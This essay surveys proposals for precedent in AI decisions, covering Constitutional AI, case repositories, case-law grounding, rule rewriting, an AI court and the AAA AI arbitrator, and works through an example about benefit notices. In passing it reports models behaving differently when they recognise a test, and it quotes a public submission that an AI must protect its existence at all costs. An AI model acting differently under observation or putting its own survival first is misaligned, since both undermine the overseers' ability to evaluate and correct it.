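*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes much the same standard, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people did predict a model's answers better when they had its explanations, though how much better depended on how the researchers altered the questions.

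An auditor could also ask the model which change would reverse its ruling, then try that change in a new session, where the earlier ruling cannot influence the result. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) calls such self-generated explanations unreliable. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at naming changes that reversed their decisions, and that prompting could make the explanations look more convincing without making them more faithful.

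Changing one fact to test a stated reason can make a sincere reason look false. If the office had also failed to provide an interpreter, System A might find a violation even with 30 days' notice, because either failure alone was enough. The auditor would have to correct both failures to see that the notice mattered. Changing one fact can also change what other facts mean. With two days' notice, the woman may have had no chance to respond, but with 30, her failure to respond may look careless.

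The test also covers only the facts the auditor thinks to change. The auditor checked whether the children mattered because they were in the file, but the model might have reacted to the woman's phrasing, or to a combination of facts whose effect doesn't show when each fact is changed separately. A model may also behave differently if it recognises an altered file as a test. OpenAI noticed more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the blog thezvi.

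The more specific the reason is, the more the auditor can test. The auditor can't predict from "two days was too short" how System A would rule for someone who had ten days. The auditor could try five, ten and 20 days to find where System A's rulings change, but that would reveal a rule System A had never published. If the ruling had said only that the notice was "inadequate in all the circumstances", the auditor would not know which fact to change.

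## Proposals and trials of precedent for AI decisions

To make AI decisions more consistent, researchers and legal scholars have proposed a shared collection of judged cases, a program that applies past outcomes to new cases, a method for rewriting vague rules, and a special court. They have tested the program and the rewriting method, but only on online comments and chatbot conversations, where nobody's legal rights were at stake.

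### Principles and worked examples

Most of these proposals respond to Constitutional AI, a method the company Anthropic introduced in 2022 for training a language model on written principles. The model first answers prompts meant to draw out harmful replies, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi (Abiri, *Public Constitutional AI*, 2024). A copy of the model criticises each answer using a principle picked at random, the model rewrites the answer, and the developers train the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its preferences guide further training.

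Anthropic's 2023 constitution listed these principles, which came from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. According to Abiri, the company refined their wording by trial and error to get the behaviour it wanted. Anyone could read the list, but it didn't show how the model would apply "respect everyone's privacy" to a particular request. That interpretation was formed during training, and nobody wrote it down for use in later cases. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a much longer document that mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants. The company said it expected to revise the document.

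OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times since, relies more on examples. It illustrates many of its principles with sample requests, each followed by a good reply and often a bad one. A reader can compare a new request with these samples, much as a lawyer compares a new case with old ones. But OpenAI writes the samples itself, usually about invented requests, and hears no arguments from people who would be on the losing side. It can also replace a sample in the next version without distinguishing or overruling it. The samples are therefore more like the illustrations a legislature attaches to a statute than like precedents.

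### Collections of judged cases

In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed getting examples from people outside the company. They started with 33 legal questions that someone might ask a chatbot. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data asks what its legal strategy should be. In August 2023, 20 legal experts met in six online workshops to discuss what a suitable reply would depend on. For the game company, they named the states where it operates, whether any of its users are children, and whether its advertisers also collect data.

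GPT-4 then wrote new versions of each question that changed one of these facts at a time. In one version the advertisers collect nothing, in another they collect data separately, and in a third they share it with the company. Paid members of the public would rate five kinds of reply to each version, from a refusal to a detailed answer citing particular laws, and correct any version that made no sense. This would produce a set of decided test cases before any real user had to bring one.

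Varying one fact at a time shows where people's judgement changes, which is what a later decider most needs to know. But the raters only score each reply for appropriateness and possible harm, and do not explain their scores. If outcomes without reasons help mainly with near-identical cases, as the refund experiments suggest, the collection would need to be very large. The paper proposes and illustrates the collection but does not test whether it improves a model's replies.

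In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, first written in 2024, Caputo (2026) objects to letting experts choose which facts to vary. Any two cases are similar and different in countless ways, and the experts' choice limits which similarities anyone will consider. For example, if no lawyer in the workshop thinks of disability, no test case will raise it.

Caputo proposes that members of the public choose principles such as fairness, and that a model generate borderline cases for each. People would decide these cases and explain their decisions, which would then guide the model in new situations. When people who chose different principles agreed on a result, the system could rely on it without settling whose reason was better, an idea Caputo takes from Cass Sunstein. He also uses the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea of higher-order principles for conflicts, for instance that a majority's preferences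 count for less when a minority's basic rights are at stake.

Caputo's objection to expert control is fair, but his alternative only moves the choice to the model that generates the borderline cases, which selects the similarities people see based on its training text. Lawyers also know things that other people may not, such as that privacy law differs between states. It would be safer to let either group add a fact to the list. Collecting people's reasons is the better part of Caputo's design, because reasons apply to more cases than ratings do. He reports no experiment and says that his suggestions need testing.

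### Past outcomes that decide the next case

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) tested a method they had first described in 2023. Their program converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers, and fetches the 15 past cases closest to the new one. A person or a language model marks each case as a precedent or as not applicable. The program then decides the new case based on the outcomes of the precedents. The person or model can choose which precedents apply, but cannot then depart from them.

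They tested the method on two tasks. Members of three Reddit communities decided whether to keep or remove comments, and two groups of paid participants rated how toxic social media posts were. Language models also did both tasks. For comparison, other participants and models used the task's written guidelines. A decision was accurate if it matched the one already on record for that community or group. The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, from using precedents rather than guidelines.

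| Community or group | Gain for people | Gain for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Had seen toxic posts but not been a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Had been a target of toxic posts | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Reddit's Coronavirus community | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Reddit's Games community | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Reddit's AmItheAsshole community | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

After marking the precedents, the human participants also gave their own decisions, which did not have to follow them. In four of the five groups, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions made with the guidelines, so in those groups reading similar cases did not clearly help unless their outcomes were binding. In the fifth group, AmItheAsshole, the free decisions were 20 points more accurate than those made with the guidelines. Chen and Zhang suspect that this community tolerates more ambiguity.

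The result fits the war-crimes experiments, in which most judges read a precedent but it had little visible effect on their decisions. A program that applies the outcome after the decider has chosen the precedents would avoid that problem. But the scoring favours binding precedents. If moderators had always removed harmless jokes about vaccines, a method that copied them would score well for removing more. The experiment shows that the program continues a group's past practice, which is useful only if that practice was sound.

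### Rewriting a rule until its readers agree

Rewriting a vague rule can also make it more precise, without precedents. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) turned Anthropic's 2023 principles into 56 rules and asked five language models whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about equal treatment and one about acting solely for humanity's benefit, the models disagreed in over 85% of conversations.

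Telling the models how to read a rule reduced their disagreement. The instructions came from methods courts use to interpret statutes, such as reading the words narrowly or following the rule's purpose. In tests of the five most divisive rules, the models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no instruction of this kind. But no single instruction worked best for every rule, and only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

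He and colleagues then changed the rules themselves. They gave one model 12 different reading instructions to simulate 12 reasonable interpreters. If p is the share of interpreters who think a reply complies, their disagreement is

D = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

which is 0 when they all agree and 1 when they split evenly. A second model read three conversations that had divided the interpreters and proposed ten new wordings of the rule. A program kept the wording with the lowest average disagreement and repeated the process, for up to ten rounds, until the improvement became negligible. In another version, the researchers trained the second model to reduce disagreement while changing as little of the text as possible.

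The researchers tested five rewritten rules on 5,000 other conversations. Average disagreement (D) over the rule "minimize overall threats to humanity" fell from 0.413 to 0.033. When one of 12 interpreters dissents, D is about 0.41, so the drop is like going from one dissenter in every conversation to one dissenter in every 13 conversations.

The new wording, however, can change what a rule requires. One rule originally required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, and the new version only forbade promoting or condoning them. A soup recipe clearly satisfies the new rule, but readers could disagree about whether it satisfies the old one, so some of the agreement may come from the rule requiring less. Seven people reviewed the revisions, and most saw no substantial change in meaning in the five final wordings. But He and colleagues accept that a rule everyone interprets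 the same way may not be the one its author intended. If someone rewrote "adequate notice" as "the office must send a letter", every interpreter would probably agree, but people who received their letter the day before their payments stopped would no longer be protected.

### A court for AI systems

Abiri proposes that the public write an AI constitution and a court interpret it. Anyone who believed that an AI system had violated a principle in the constitution could bring a case. For example, the court might rule against a lending system that refused qualified applicants from minority neighbourhoods more often than white applicants with similar finances. The court would publish its rulings in a searchable collection, and developers of the most capable models would have to train them on the current constitution and case law. Governments could protect developers that complied from lawsuits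 or fine those that didn't, and independent auditors would test the models in use.

Abiri's court could overrule precedents, a power that no body in the other proposals has. The court's main weakness is delay. Abiri accepts that developers cannot keep retraining a model already in use, so a ruling would mostly influence the next model. The lending system could go on refusing the same applicants for months after losing a case. An operator could immediately add the ruling to the text of each new case, but this may not change the model's decisions, just as the outcomes of other customers' requests had little effect on DeepSeek's. A binding step like Chen and Zhang's would work sooner, because the program could apply a ruling on the day the court issued it.

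A company that operates in 50 countries might face 50 constitutions, and smaller countries may be unable to enforce theirs. Abiri leaves open how to solve this problem and whether the American guarantee of free speech would let a government dictate how companies train their models.

### An AI system that drafts awards

The American Arbitration Association, which runs private alternatives to court, already uses an AI system to draft binding decisions. According to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the service opened in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. Both parties must agree to use it.

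A human arbitrator makes the final decision. The National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) describes the steps. The system summarises the case, and the parties check the summary and comment on it. The arbitrator considers their comments and confirms how the system should structure its legal analysis. The system then drafts an award, which the arbitrator reviews, changes if necessary and issues. The association reports that in early tests the system cut time by 20–25% and costs by at least 35%, compared with its ordinary procedure for such cases.

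The parties never see the draft, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, so the loser cannot tell whether the arbitrator changed anything. The document does not say whether the association publishes the awards, but it says that the system learned from real awards in a way that protects confidentiality, which suggests that outsiders cannot read those awards. These more than 1,500 awards influence new decisions, but a party presumably cannot cite one, distinguish it or argue that it was wrong. The arrangement is close to a tribunal that follows a secret file of its own rulings, except that a person takes responsibility for each decision. Businesses may not mind, since they often choose arbitration because it is private, but someone claiming a public right has more reason to object.

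The association also offers a partial substitute for published precedents, the Resolution Simulator, which it announced in March (American Arbitration Association, 2026). The simulator uses the same reasoning to give one party a non-binding prediction from that party's own submissions. A builder can learn roughly how the system would assess the dispute, but still has no earlier ruling to hold the arbitrator to.

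Volokh argued that if judges consistently adopt the opinions an AI assistant drafts, it makes sense to let the assistant decide, and he suggested trying this in arbitration. The association could help test his idea by publishing how often its arbitrators change a draft. A low figure could mean either that the drafts are good or that the arbitrators hardly check them. Putting deliberate mistakes in a few practice drafts would help show how carefully the arbitrators check.

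Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) reported in May that the association planned to extend the service to other kinds of dispute later in the year. The association considered the service unsuitable, at least for now, for disputes with live witnesses or complicated facts. Many disputes about rights fall into this group because they depend on what an official said or did.

### Four rulings on adequate notice

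In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required "timely and adequate notice" before a state stops someone's welfare payments. It declined to say that New York City's seven days' notice was always too short, so much of the phrase's meaning remained unsettled. Suppose an AI enforcer rules on complaints that a benefits office gave inadequate notice. Before it publishes a ruling, a program checks the ruling against earlier ones using the reason model, under which later decisions must be consistent with how earlier decisions ranked the factors. A human tribunal hears appeals and maintains the list of factors. It has defined one factor, "short notice", as less than seven days between the arrival of the notice letter and the end of payments.

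| Case | Factors present | Ruling and reason | Step that needs a human authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans | Short notice; letter explained the grounds | For Evans, because of short notice | Defining "short notice" |
| Farah | Short notice; letter explained the grounds | For Farah, because of short notice | None for the consistency check |
| Grant | Short notice; letter explained the grounds; earlier interview | For the office, because of the interview | Approving the interview as a new factor |
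| Hoang | Short notice; letter explained the grounds; earlier interview | For the office, then for Hoang on appeal | Hearing the appeal and overruling Grant |

Evans received her letter three days before her payments stopped. The letter explained clearly why the office was stopping them, but the AI enforcer rules that she had too little time to respond. It publishes the facts without her name and cites the short notice as its reason, treating short notice as more important than a clear explanation.

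Farah had five days, and his letter was unusually thorough. The AI enforcer drafts a ruling for the office, reasoning that the letter explained everything. The program rejects the draft because both cases involved both factors and the two rulings would rank them in opposite orders. The letter's thoroughness makes no difference because it is not listed as a separate factor. The AI enforcer therefore rules for Farah. Nobody had to supervise the check, and Farah could have run it himself.

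Grant had only two days to prepare his answer, but officials had interviewed him about the same accusation a month earlier. The AI enforcer proposes to distinguish Evans because the interview had already given Grant time to prepare. The program finds no conflict, but it would also find none if the proposed factor were that Grant's letter came in a blue envelope, so someone has to decide whether an earlier interview should count. The tribunal quickly approves the factor without hearing from anyone who represents other claimants.

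Hoang had four days' notice. Officials had interviewed her six weeks before, but nobody mentioned then that her payments might stop. Under Grant, the AI enforcer must rule for the office, and Hoang appeals. She tells the tribunal that people cannot prepare an answer to a decision nobody has proposed.

The tribunal agrees with her, but it cannot distinguish Grant's case on this ground because officials had not warned him either. A rule that required a warning would change the result in his case, so the tribunal must either overrule that decision or leave Hoang without a remedy. It overrules the decision and holds that short notice outweighs an interview in which nobody mentioned stopping payments. The operator keeps Grant's case in the case base, marked as overruled and linked to the tribunal's reasons.

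By then, say, 140 other people have lost their cases because of Grant. Each ruling cites the precedent it relied on, so the operator can find all of these cases in seconds. The tribunal or the legislature still has to decide whether to reopen them, including those of people who missed the deadline to appeal.

A language model could have written the tribunal's opinion in Hoang, perhaps well. The power to overrule still requires a human authority, because it has to come from outside the system under review. If the operator's own model could overrule, the operator could change people's rights by editing the model's instructions. The University of Chicago Law School reports that Eric Posner, in his April 2026 lecture, named the institutional structure around judges as another obstacle to replacing them. Courts answer to higher courts, deal with other jurisdictions and respond to political and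 social pressure. A second model acting as an appeals court would copy the hierarchy, but its authority would still have to come from people the public can hold to account.

### Early errors, too many cases and new models

Grant shows how one early mistake can spread. Chen and Zhang treat every past judgement as reliable, so their method would have copied the mistake too, and false outcomes in a case base strongly influenced the models that Yao and colleagues tested. Appeals help only if someone brings one, and a person who has just lost her income may not manage it. The tribunal could therefore make new rulings provisional, so that they guide later decisions but do not bind until it has confirmed them, though people would have less certainty in the meantime. Mistakes are still easier to correct in published precedent than in a trained model, where nobody can locate the effect of a bad award.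 Anyone can point to Grant and ask the tribunal to overrule it.

Another objection is that nobody could read all the precedents, since an AI enforcer might publish more rulings in a week than a lawyer reads in a career. Chen and Zhang's results suggest that a decider may need only a few at a time. For two of their groups, accuracy barely improved beyond about three to five retrieved cases, though for the Games community it was still rising at ten. Results were erratic when the program retrieved only one or three cases.

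A search for similar texts can still miss the case that matters. The date a letter arrived may decide a claim but take up one line in a 40-page file, so the search may return files that are similar in other ways. The consistency program avoids this problem by comparing the recorded factors of every case, but it depends on someone having recorded them correctly. Claimants would need access to both tools on the same terms as the office, or a large case base would mainly help the side with the better search engine.

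If an operator replaces the model, the new one might read the same cases differently. Feng and colleagues count it as an advantage that their collection of cases is not trained into any model, so an operator can take it to the next one. However, in a study by He and colleagues, five models disagreed about the same rules. All five tended to read rules broadly, but the strength of that tendency varied by model and by rule. A new model might count a five-minute phone call as an "interview" when the old one did not.

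Operators can reduce this risk by giving the new model explicit reading instructions and rerunning old files before the switch. If the new model would decide Evans differently, the operator should correct the model or ask the tribunal to overrule Evans, because replacing software does not give anyone authority to change a precedent. This approach works for published cases with recorded facts, but less well for matters the old model settled only through consistent practice, because there is no ruling to compare.

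### Control over the record, and whether it can change

Whoever decides which rulings bind can slant the law even if each ruling is defensible, as the selection of immigration precedents suggested. Among the AI proposals, Feng and colleagues' design gives this power to researchers and experts, Caputo's gives it to members of the public, and Abiri's gives it to a court. Public involvement does not remove the problem, because somebody still has to organise the results. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution. The participants submitted over 1,100 statements, according to He and colleagues, including one that an AI "must protect its existence at all costs". Anthropic had to filter out contradictory and unserious proposals and reword the rest. Caputo complains that the process was majoritarian and left minority views aside.

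When an AI enforcer reviews an office's decisions, the most important safeguard is probably to give that office no say in which rulings bind. The tribunal could also publish its criteria, let claimants' groups nominate rulings, and let anyone cite a ruling it had not selected. These safeguards don't help if the operator withholds rulings altogether.

The last objection is that a system built on its own past decisions will stop developing. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt has warned that writing law into code and data can freeze the future by repeating the past on a larger scale. In a 2019 article, Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman expected AI adjudication to favour what they call codified justice, which treats people in standard ways, over equitable justice, which leaves room for discretion in the individual case. In Chen and Zhang's experiment, for example, a participant who noticed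 that her community had become more tolerant, and decided accordingly, would have scored worse for it. Chen and Zhang themselves note that a community's norms shift as its members change.

Human precedent also preserves the past, but courts have changed it. *Gideon* overruled *Betts* partly because different judges, over 20 years, kept finding special circumstances in new cases. One model that decides every case in the same way would produce far fewer of these exceptions, so new arguments would have to come from claimants, their lawyers and the tribunal. Caputo also proposes regular public deliberation about how models extend past cases, much as Congress can pass a law to reverse a court's reading of a statute.

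Precedents could also expire after, say, five years unless the tribunal renewed them, though this would make the law less predictable just before each renewal. A check that takes less work would be to have people decide a small random sample of cases without seeing the precedents. If they repeatedly reached a different result from the AI enforcer, the tribunal would have evidence, without waiting for an appeal, that a precedent no longer matched what people considered fair.
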